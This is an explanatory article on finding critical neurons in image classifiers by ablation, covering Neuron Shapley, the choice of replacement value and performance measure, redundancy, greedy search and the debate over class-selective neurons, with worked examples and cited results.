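# Finding the critical neurons of an image classifier by removing them: Neuron Shapley and class-specific responsible neurons

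## Neurons in an image classifier and what removing one can show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category, such as "zebra" or "ski resort", from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, and reading millions of weights one by one explains very little.

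Researchers therefore also experiment on classifiers by switching off some of a network's internal units, or neurons, and measuring what it then gets wrong. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used an idea from game theory to score and rank 17,216 units in Inception-v3, a well-known classifier of everyday objects. Removing the 30 highest-scoring units effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy.

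### From image to predicted class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a version of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier from 2014. This version sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a bank of filters. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image. At each position it multiplies the values underneath by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In symbols, filter *k* produces at position *p* the value

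$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{q} w_{k,c,q}\, x_c(p+q)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is channel *c* of the input (red, say), *q* runs over the small neighbourhood that the filter covers, $w$ stands for the weights and $b_k$ for the constant. The outputs at all positions form a new grid, which is the filter's channel, or feature map. Its values are high wherever the picture contains the pattern that the weights match.

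The next layer takes these channels as input and applies its own filters to them in the same way. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, and between groups the network halves the height and width of the grids. In the last group, each grid measures only 14 by 14, but each layer has 512 filters. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each unit takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. The last of these layers outputs one number per class, called the class score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

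*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes what the filters of a related network, VGG-M, respond to most strongly. Early filters respond to edges, intermediate ones to complex textures, and those in the final layer to object-like images. Some intermediate filters have no good verbal description.

In this field, a neuron is a unit whose output an experimenter can switch off as a whole. In a fully connected layer, that output is a single number. In a convolutional layer, the unit is a filter and its output is a whole channel, which has 196 numbers in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adopted this convention in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Ghorbani and Zou did too, so Neuron Shapley as they applied it scores filters. However, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important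 Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sorts "neurons" by the absolute value of their weight, so it seems to use the word for a single weight. One filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 contains 4,608 weights, so a count of critical neurons in one sense can't be compared with a count in the other.

### Overall accuracy and class recall

Removal experiments often use two measures. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly. Class recall, sometimes called class accuracy, is the share of images of one class that it assigns to that class. A removal can greatly reduce recall for one class while barely changing overall accuracy, as in this invented example of a classifier with four classes and 1,000 test images.

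| Class | Test images | Correct before removal | Correct after removal | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 400 | 360 | 358 | 90% | 89.5% |
| Forest | 350 | 315 | 315 | 90% | 90% |
| Street | 230 | 184 | 187 | 80% | 81.3% |
| Ski resort | 20 | 16 | 2 | 80% | 10% |
| All images | 1,000 | 875 | 862 | 87.5% (overall accuracy) | 86.2% (overall accuracy) |

The classifier now recognises almost no ski resorts, but its overall accuracy has fallen by just 1.3 points because ski resorts make up only 2% of the test images. If the four classes were of equal size, overall accuracy would be the plain average of the four recalls, and it would fall from 85% to about 68%.

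Real test sets usually have classes of equal size, but they have hundreds of them, so a large loss in one class still barely changes the average. With 365 equal classes, a loss of 70 points in one lowers the average by about 0.2 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found this pattern in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained on 365 scene classes. When they removed one unit that responded to beds, accuracy dropped by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms, but overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4%. The unit would have seemed unimportant from the overall accuracy alone.

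The table also shows a small gain for street scenes, and such gains occur in practice. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed one unit from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but the network became 5.7 points better at recognising fives.

### Why researchers remove neurons instead of only watching them

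The older way to study a neuron, which also takes less computation, is to collect the images that activate it most. If they all contain snow, the neuron looks like a snow detector. Ghorbani and Zou object that a network has too many neurons to inspect this way, so people choose which ones to inspect more or less arbitrarily. The images also show only what the neuron responds to, not whether the classifier's output depends on that response.

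Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, make this point with two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is the set of inputs that drive it, and its projective field is its effect on what comes later. Activations reveal only the receptive field, so a highly active unit can lower the score of the correct class without its activation map showing this.

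The images that activate a neuron most strongly don't fully show what drives it. *What is Missing?* (2026) tested whether pasting a neuron's least activating image patches into a picture changes the neuron's response more than pasting in random patches. This held for 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in the final layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, which means that nearly all of them also encode the absence of something.

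A neuron's activity may not reflect its effect on the network's output. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compared the two in a small recurrent network that predicts a time series. One node's activity was almost flat, but the node had a large effect on the output because later operations magnified its signal. That network is not an image classifier, but convolutional classifiers also pass every signal through many later operations.

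Removing a neuron directly tests whether the classifier's predictions depend on it. The experimenter replaces the neuron's output with a value that carries no information about the current image, such as zero or the neuron's average output, then runs the test images again with all the weights unchanged. If the predictions change, they depended on that neuron. The choice of replacement value affects the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, describes the result as the causal importance of a component. Finding out how components act on one another takes other experiments.

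### The comparison with brain lesions

Researchers often call this procedure ablation, a term also used in neuroscience, where brain damage has long served as evidence of what the brain's parts do. The review *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* traces the approach to Broca and Wernicke in the 19th century. Its best-known later case is the patient H.M., whom Brenda Milner and colleagues studied after surgeons had removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. His ability to form new memories was severely impaired, and the researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. The method's strength is that it links a brain region to a behaviour causally, not merely by correlation.

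Networks are much better subjects for lesion studies. Natural lesions have ragged edges, and the patient's abilities before the injury are often unknown. In a network, the experimenter can remove exactly one neuron, compare results on the same images before and after, then put the neuron back and go on to the next. The network also doesn't recover unless somebody retrains it, though retraining can work quickly. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one layer of VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, and a single pass of retraining brought its top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's top five predictions) back to within one point of the original. A removal effect therefore describes the trained network as it stands and does not show that the task required that neuron. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) similarly criticizes studies that use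 single removals to decide whether networks need neurons tuned to one class.

The damage that follows a brain lesion does not by itself show what the lost part did, and the same caution applies to removing neurons from a classifier. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains that an injury also disturbs distant, intact regions of the brain, so locating the lesion is not the same as locating the lost function. Similarly, after neurons are removed, a classifier's later layers receive combinations of values that may never have occurred in training, and part of the damage may come from how those layers respond to them.

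Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the lesion method on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip family behind the Atari video game system, and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining transistors stopped just one game. The transistors carry out elementary operations such as addition, and one game needs some transistors that another does not. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

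They add that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been performing a single operation over and over. This is a reason to measure narrow behaviours in classifiers, such as the recall of one class, though even recognising zebras must involve many operations at once. A filter whose removal ruins zebra recall may detect stripes, but it may equally supply a general signal that zebra images need more than others do.

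With enough computing time, an experiment can find the neurons whose removal causes the largest change in a classifier. It is harder to determine whether the intact model relies on those neurons, partly because neurons can substitute for one another.

### Redundancy, necessary sets and sufficient sets

Redundancy means that several neurons carry the same information, so losing one does little harm. Suppose two filters both detect stripes, and the later layers need a signal from only one of them to recognise a zebra. The classifier can still recognise zebras after losing either filter, but not after losing both. An experimenter who removes only one filter at a time will wrongly conclude that stripes do not matter.

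Meyes and colleagues found a similar case in a digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. They removed units singly and in pairs. The network misclassified more than half of all the sixes when units 12 and 19 were both removed, but it classified those same sixes correctly when only one of the two was removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, raise the same difficulty for lesion studies in general, since functions often arise from coalitions of interacting elements.

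It therefore makes sense to study sets of neurons as well as single ones. A set is necessary if the behaviour fails when the experimenter removes the set and keeps everything else. To test whether a set is sufficient, the experimenter keeps only that set and checks whether the behaviour remains. Neuroscientists may instead test sufficiency by activating neurons and watching for the behaviour. A set can have either property without the other. In the zebra example, each stripe filter might be enough for the later layers without being necessary, because the other one can replace it.

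Bau and colleagues ran both tests on the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier. They ranked its 512 units by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts in the training images, then removed whole groups and measured the effect on new images. Their measure, which differs from class recall, was the accuracy of telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two sides balanced so that guessing scores 50%.

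| Units working in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

By this measure, the 20 units are nearly both necessary and sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. The four most important detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which makes intuitive sense. But all the other layers were intact throughout, so the 20 units were sufficient only in combination with the rest of the network.

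Melander and colleagues ran the same two tests on ResNet-50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Channels chosen by their estimated contribution to the output were more reliably necessary and sufficient than channels chosen by activation, and removing fewer of them was enough to stop the network from recognizing a class.

Such a claim is interesting only when the set is small, because the complete network is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out for language models. It is hard to show that a set is as small as it could be. Removing each member in turn and checking whether the behaviour breaks is not enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a counterexample with three components, in which removing any one breaks the behaviour but removing a particular two together leaves it intact. This can happen when two components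 cancel each other out, so that removing only one lets the other distort the output, while the third can produce the behaviour alone. All three would look indispensable in a single-removal experiment, although two of them are not needed.

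## How a neuron is removed and how the damage is measured

The apparent damage from removing a neuron depends partly on the value the experimenter substitutes for the neuron's output. It also depends on the performance measure V, a number computed from the altered network's predictions.

### Setting the output to zero

The simplest way to remove a filter is to replace its output with zeros. The network processes an image as usual up to that filter, the experimenter sets every value in the filter's channel to zero, and the later layers process the result. Morcos and colleagues removed units in this way, changing the activations but not the weights.

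Zhou and colleagues instead set a filter's weights and its constant to zero, so that its sum is zero at every position of every image. The constant must also be zero because a filter with zero weights and a positive constant would output that constant everywhere.

Changing the weights doesn't always silence a filter. Many networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales a filter's sum *z* before the network replaces negative values with zero. In a trained network it computes

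$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z - m}{s} + \beta$$

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of *z* recorded during training, and γ and β are learned numbers. If *z* is zero, *y* equals β − γ*m*/*s*, which may well be positive. Meyes and colleagues zeroed weights and constants in a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation and describe this as eliminating any activation of the filter. That is only true if β − γ*m*/*s* is zero or negative for that filter. Overwriting the output after normalisation avoids the problem.

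Even a true zero can mislead. Suppose a neuron's output is always close to 5, say 4.9 on half of the images and 5.1 on the other half. It carries almost no information about the image. A unit in the next layer computes

$$\max(0,\; 0.4a - 2 + r)$$

where *a* is the neuron's output and *r* is the total signal from all the other neurons, which lies between 0 and 1.5. Since 0.4 × 5 = 2, the first two terms cancel and the unit outputs roughly *r*. If the experimenter sets *a* to zero, the sum becomes *r* − 2, which is negative for every image, so the unit outputs zero from then on. Everything in *r* is lost, although it came from other neurons. If the experimenter fixes *a* at 5 instead, the unit's output changes by just 0.04.

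The network depends on this neuron in one sense, since it fails when the 5 disappears. But a fixed number could replace the neuron's output, so the damage doesn't show that the neuron detects anything.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a case where zeroing exaggerated how much a model depended on the values removed. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. Some models add a few "register" tokens that belong to no patch. In the small version of DINOv3, zeroing the four registers after every layer cut the accuracy of a classifier trained on the model's output from 62.0% to 25.4%. When they replaced the registers with their average values, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers from other images, accuracy stayed at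 62.0% or 62.1%. For this task, the model needed plausible values in the registers, but they didn't have to come from the image being classified.

### Fixing the output at its average

Ghorbani and Zou remove a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, although they call this "zeroing out" the filter. They use the mean to block the flow of information through the filter while preserving the average signal that the next layer receives.

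A neuron's output can be written as its average plus a deviation that depends on the image. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, explains for attention heads, zeroing removes both parts and mean removal takes away only the deviation. If the output has mean μ and standard deviation σ, replacing it with a constant *c* changes it by an average squared amount of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

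This average is smallest when *c* = μ. The table gives its square root, the typical change, for the neuron above and for a second invented neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest.

| Replacement | Typical change | Neuron always near 5 (μ = 5, σ = 0.1) | Neuron usually at 0 (μ = 1, σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | √(μ² + σ²) | 5.00 | 3.16 |
| Mean | σ | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Output from another random image | √2 σ | 0.14 | 4.24 |

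The smallest change to a neuron's output doesn't always do the least damage. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean hurt performance more than zeroing them, so they used zero. The second neuron illustrates one possible reason. Zeroing it leaves its output unchanged on 90% of the images, while mean removal feeds the next layer a value of 1 on every image, which the neuron never outputs.

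The choice between setting a neuron's output to zero and setting it to its mean matters more when the mean is further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven language models. In the five models whose average activations were almost exactly zero, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The choice is also likely to matter for the filters of a typical convolutional classifier, which can't output negative values and so have means above zero unless they never respond.

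The experimenter must also decide which images to average over. Mean removal deletes what varies across those images and keeps what they share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out for language tasks. Averaging over a single class can therefore hide a neuron's importance to that class. For example, a stripe filter might output about 8 on zebras and 0.5 on an average image. If the experimenter averages over zebra photographs only, removal fixes the filter at 8, the later layers still receive a strong stripe signal, and zebra recall barely changes. Averaging over all classes fixes the filter at 0.5 and removes the stripe signal.

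### Using another image's output

The experimenter can also record the neuron's output on a different image and insert it while the network processes the original image. This is often called resampling. The inserted value is one that the neuron actually produces, and if the experimenter chooses the other image at random, the value carries no information about the original.

A replacement value taken from another image carries information about that image. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the example of a classifier that has two possible input images and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that component stopped carrying information, the classifier should give each class a probability of 50%. With the component's value from the other image, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 100%. Li and Janson call the first kind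 of damage deletion and the second spoofing, meaning that the replacement inserts a false signal.

Resampling also makes a change about √2 times as large as mean removal does, because both the original value and the new one deviate from the mean. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested both methods on 12 blocks (large groups of units) of an image classifier, using 50,000 images. Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none, although the blocks ranked almost identically under the two methods. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several replacements in language models and vision transformers. Resampling was usually the most harmful, and no single method was always the least harmful.

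### Choosing the constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson propose searching for the best constant directly. Let *f* be the intact network and *f<sub>c</sub>* the same network with one component fixed at *c*. Their method, optimal ablation, uses

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(f_c(X),\, f(X)\big)\big]$$

where *L* measures how far the altered predictions are from the original ones. In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, the stepwise method that also trains networks.

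No replacement chosen independently of the image can do less damage by this measure than the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses that different constants would produce, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. If another such replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from false signals, because the best constant removes just as much information about the image.

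That excess was large in their test of GPT-2-small on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean removal, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zeroing. By this reasoning, about two-thirds of the damage from mean removal was an artefact. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of a language model, so the percentages may be quite different for single filters in an image classifier.

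The mean would be the best constant if the rest of the network were linear and *L* were squared error, but real networks are far from linear. Ghorbani and Zou's choice is still practical because they can compute each filter's mean once and reuse it in every coalition. The best constant for a filter can change depending on which other filters are removed, so finding it would require a new search for each coalition. Even the best constant may leave some false signal, because every possible value might carry information to the later layers.

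### What the later layers receive

Removing a neuron gives the later layers unfamiliar inputs even if the replacement value is realistic. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that never occurred before. For example, the filters for hooves and grass may respond as they do to a zebra while the stripe filter has the value it takes on a plain sofa. Li and Janson add that an unfamiliar combination is harmless if the later layers respond to it just as they would to the original.

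The disturbance can grow as it passes through the network. Parodi and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the attention pattern, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others. On their scale, where zero means no change, zeroing the registers changed the pattern in the last layer of DINOv3 by 0.18, while replacing them with their averages changed it by 0.001.

Normalisation can amplify the shift further. In the example of the neuron that is always close to 5, batch normalisation might follow the sum 0.4*a* − 2 + *r*. If that sum had a standard deviation of 0.4 during training, zeroing the neuron shifts it by 2, or five standard deviations, and normalisation passes on a shift of 5γ. The less the sum varied in training, the larger this shift becomes. However, Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with batch normalisation withstood the removal of many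 filters better than networks trained without it.

Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales a set of units according to their values on the current image, so changing one unit can change all the others in the set. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) measured the effect of removals by the fall in class scores in convolutional networks, but used accuracy for transformers because layer normalisation can suppress differences in the scores even when the final decision changes.

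Retraining would let the later layers adapt, but it would also change the network under study. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* sets the largest weights to zero and retrains the rest while holding the removed weights at zero, so it measures how well the remaining weights can learn to replace them. Ghorbani and Zou keep all weights fixed, partly because retraining the network for every coalition would take too much computation.

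Another option is to train the network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so that the later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. This makes zeroing a fairer test, but it also changes the network being tested. Li and Janson object that dropout encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components. Ghorbani and Zou trained a small face classifier with and without dropout on its filters. The dropout version was slightly less accurate (95.0% against 98.0%), and its filters' importance scores were closer to zero.

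A control removal can show how much of the damage is specific to what the experimenter removed. Kousar and Zia compared each mean removal with a disturbance of the same size at the same place, but with its channels shuffled. In the smallest of three versions of MambaVision, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled disturbance did nearly the same damage. A drop in accuracy may therefore show mainly that the network is sensitive at that place. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance. But the shuffled disturbance isn't a perfectly neutral control. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real removal.

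For sets of filters, a simpler control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen filters. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) tested whether certain channels help a classifier recognise objects at different sizes. For one block, its control used only random channels whose removal did more damage on ordinary images than removing the channels of interest. If removing the channels of interest then does more damage than the control on resized images, their general importance can't explain the difference.

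### Choosing the performance measure V

Ghorbani and Zou treat V as a black box that takes any version of the network and returns a number. V can be overall accuracy, class recall, or the class score of a single photograph. Using the class score can show which neurons mattered for that prediction, but they may not matter for other photographs of the same class.

V can also measure a failure. Ghorbani and Zou studied attacks that add invisible changes to an image to make the classifier predict a class the attacker chose. They set V to the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images, so a filter scores high if it helps the attack more than it helps normal classification. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the scores for overall accuracy, so a neuron's importance depends on the choice of V.

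Accuracy and recall count an image as correct if the right class has the highest score, however narrow the lead. The loss that networks usually minimise in training is more sensitive, because it rises whenever the probability *p* that the network gives to the correct class falls. For one image, the loss is −ln *p*. The next table shows *p* for four images in an invented two-class classifier, where a prediction is correct if *p* is above 0.5.

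| | Intact network | Without neuron A | Without neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Image 2 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Image 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Image 4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Average loss | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Removing neuron A makes the network lose most of its confidence in three images but changes no predictions. Removing neuron B makes it misclassify one image that was already close to the threshold. Accuracy therefore drops only when B is removed, even though removing A increases the loss far more. Accuracy is especially likely to miss neurons like A when redundancy keeps the correct class's score only slightly above the others.

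The loss has no upper limit, so a few images with a tiny *p* can dominate the average. It also combines the model's confidence and its ability to tell classes apart in one number. Kousar and Zia found that removing the last attention block of their smallest model raised the average probability of the correct class but lowered accuracy. They therefore also recorded the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 classes, which stays the same if all the scores grow or shrink by the same factor. In that model, real and shuffled removals did almost the same damage when measured by rank, but differed in almost every block when measured by log-probability. Reporting both accuracy and the loss is safer than reporting either alone.

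Most of these measures compare predictions with the correct labels. Li and Janson prefer to compare them with the intact network's predictions, because they want to explain what the network does, including its mistakes. If a removal corrects an error, V improves when measured against the labels but worsens when measured against the intact network's predictions. Labels are the better standard for repairing a classifier.

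### Separate images for ranking and testing

An experimenter who ranks neurons by the damage their removal causes on one set of images must measure the final damage on a different set. Otherwise chance will make the selected neurons look more important than they are.

Suppose that none of the 512 filters in a layer has any real effect on zebra recall, but that measuring each effect on a small set of zebra photographs introduces chance errors with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If these errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest of the 512 apparent drops will be around 12 points. On new photographs, the average drop from removing that filter would be zero. A search that compares thousands of filters, or many combinations of them, is even more likely to find large drops that are due to chance.

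The risk is greatest for single classes because they have few images. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images but only 50 per class. Ghorbani and Zou used 25,000 to compute the scores and 25,000 for testing, which leaves about 25 per class for each, so one image changes a class's recall by about 4 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy drops on images held out from training, which prevents memorised training images from distorting the results. But if they used the same held-out images both to choose the units and to report the damage, the choice could still reflect peculiarities of those images.

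The choice of images used to compute the means matters less. Kousar and Zia computed their means from 256 images that were also among their 50,000 test images. When they recalculated the results on 48,000 images not used in any mean, no effect changed by more than 0.024 points. A constant found by optimal ablation needs more care, because it is tuned to reduce the loss on particular images, and removing a neuron may therefore appear to do less damage on those images than on others.

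## Removing neurons one at a time or greedily

The simplest search for critical neurons removes each one separately, puts it back, and ranks the neurons by the damage. If *N* is the set of all *n* neurons and *V(S)* is the performance of the network when only the neurons in *S* work, the leave-one-out effect of neuron *i* is

$$\Delta_i = V(N) - V(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The search runs the whole set of test images through the network *n* + 1 times, once with the network intact and once with each neuron removed. Kousar and Zia needed about two minutes to run 50,000 images through the smallest MambaVision on a modest graphics processor. At that speed, the 17,217 runs for the filters of Inception-v3 would take 24 days. Several processors can share the work, because no removal depends on the result of another. The same runs can be used for every class, since the experimenter can compute the recall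 of each class from one set of predictions.

### Greedy removal

Greedy removal builds up a set. At each step it removes the neuron that most lowers V, given those already gone. If *R<sub>t</sub>* is the set of neurons removed after *t* steps, starting from an empty set, then

$$i_t = \arg\min_{i\,\notin R_{t-1}} V\big(N\setminus (R_{t-1}\cup\{i\})\big), \qquad R_t = R_{t-1}\cup\{i_t\}$$

Step *t* has to try *n* − *t* + 1 candidates, so removing *k* neurons takes

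$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}(n-t+1) = kn - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

evaluations, plus one for the intact network. Removing 30 filters from Inception-v3 would take about 516,000, or almost two years at two minutes each. Each class also needs its own search, although a search for one class only has to use that class's images. Experimenters can cut the cost further by searching a single layer. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, and removing ten of them greedily takes 2,515 evaluations.

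An option that takes less computation is to rank the neurons by their leave-one-out effects and remove the top *k* together. This works less well when the effects overlap. Suppose one filter detects the edges of stripes and a filter in the next layer turns those edges into a stripe signal. Removing either one lowers zebra recall by 30 points, and removing both also lowers it by 30, because the stripe signal depends on both filters. The ranking puts both near the top, whereas greedy removal removes one and then picks a different neuron, since removing the other would have no further effect.

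Greedy removal can still miss the most damaging set. For example, a network might have two filters that carry the same stripe signal and two others that detect hooves and grass.

| Filters removed | Zebra recall |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One stripe filter (either) | 89% |
| Grass | 84% |
| Hooves | 80% |
| Grass and one stripe filter | 82% |
| Hooves and one stripe filter | 78% |
| Hooves and grass | 72% |
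| Both stripe filters | 20% |

The search removes the hoof filter first and the grass filter second, which leaves recall at 72%. Removing the two stripe filters instead would have lowered it to 20%, but removing either one alone lowers recall too little for the search to choose it.

### Class selectivity and overall performance

Single removals became the main evidence in a dispute about selective neurons. A neuron that responds to one class and to little else is easy to describe, and researchers had often taken such neurons as the key to how a network works. Morcos and colleagues tested whether they matter more than others. They measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

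$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's average output on the class for which this average is highest, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its average output on all the other classes. For a filter, they first averaged the output over all positions in the image. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. A stripe filter that averages 8 on zebras and 0.5 on everything else has an index of (8 − 0.5)/(8 + 0.5), or 0.88.

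Morcos and colleagues compared each neuron's selectivity with the rise in test loss after its removal, in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The ResNet-50 results were similar. They concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying such units, or the images that excite them most, may mislead researchers.

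The link may be weak partly because the index is a ratio and so ignores the size of the output. A filter that averages 0.08 on zebras and 0.005 elsewhere also scores 0.88, though it may have little effect on the next layer. Zhou and colleagues later found that the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights was a good predictor of how much removing the filter would reduce accuracy, both overall and on single classes. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score, and that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as stripes that several classes may share.

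### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied that a unit's importance should be judged by its effect on individual classes, not on overall performance. In one of their examples, removing the bed unit described earlier hurt accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms but barely changed overall accuracy. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single removal in the layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

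Both findings can hold because overall accuracy averages the changes over all classes. For example, in a classifier with 365 equally common classes, removing unit A might lower accuracy by 23 points on one class and 15 points on another, without affecting the rest. Overall accuracy would then fall by 38/365, or about 0.1 points. If removing unit B lowered accuracy by 1 point on every class, overall accuracy would fall by 1 point. Unit B would be about ten times as important as A measured by overall accuracy, but A would be 23 times as important as B measured by the largest drop in any class. If selective units tend to resemble A, removing them will tend to reduce overall accuracy slightly and accuracy on particular classes much more.

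Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Morcos and colleagues used test loss, which also averages over all images, so it would hide damage to particular classes.

Such damage is easier to see in the average when there are fewer classes. In Meyes and colleagues' digit classifier, removing a unit that mattered almost exclusively for ones lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set. Removing a unit with a broader role lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with losses of more than 80 points for ones, fours, sevens and nines.

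The largest drop among 365 classes will usually be above zero by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing single units with removing random mixtures of units. They rotated the layer's outputs into an equal number of random mixtures, set one to zero and rotated the result back. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a single unit did. Since chance would inflate both figures, the difference suggests that single units specialise. This specialisation depends on training, though. Dropout on the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the largest class drops there, and batch normalisation also lowered them.

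It is less clear how well selectivity predicts damage to single classes. Zhou and colleagues described the correlation as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original study, reported a magnitude of about 0.22 and called it relatively weak. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly 5% of the variation. They noted that some highly selective units were critical for a class but many were unimportant.

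A neuron's selectivity for every class is more useful than its single highest score for predicting which class its removal will hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to make this prediction from the full set of selectivities, using neurons from three copies of AlexNet, then tested it on two other copies. The model picked the right class out of 365 for 38% of the neurons, which is far better than guessing but still wrong for most of them.

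They also applied greedy removal to the last convolutional layer, with a separate search for each class. Removing five units lowered the recall of the target class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. For some classes, recall was very low after 10 to 15 removals. Removing random units made almost no difference. The gap is too wide to be mostly chance, even if they chose the units and measured the damage on the same images.

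### Comparing neurons across layers

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) offered another explanation for the negative result on selectivity. They trained small fully connected networks on digits, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, and scored each neuron by how much information its output carries about the class. Then they removed neurons cumulatively, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores.

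When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing neurons at random. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first hidden layer, where they detect general features. Each feature gives little information about the class on its own, but the second layer builds its class-specific signals from them. Within a single layer, removing the more informative or more selective neurons generally did more harm.

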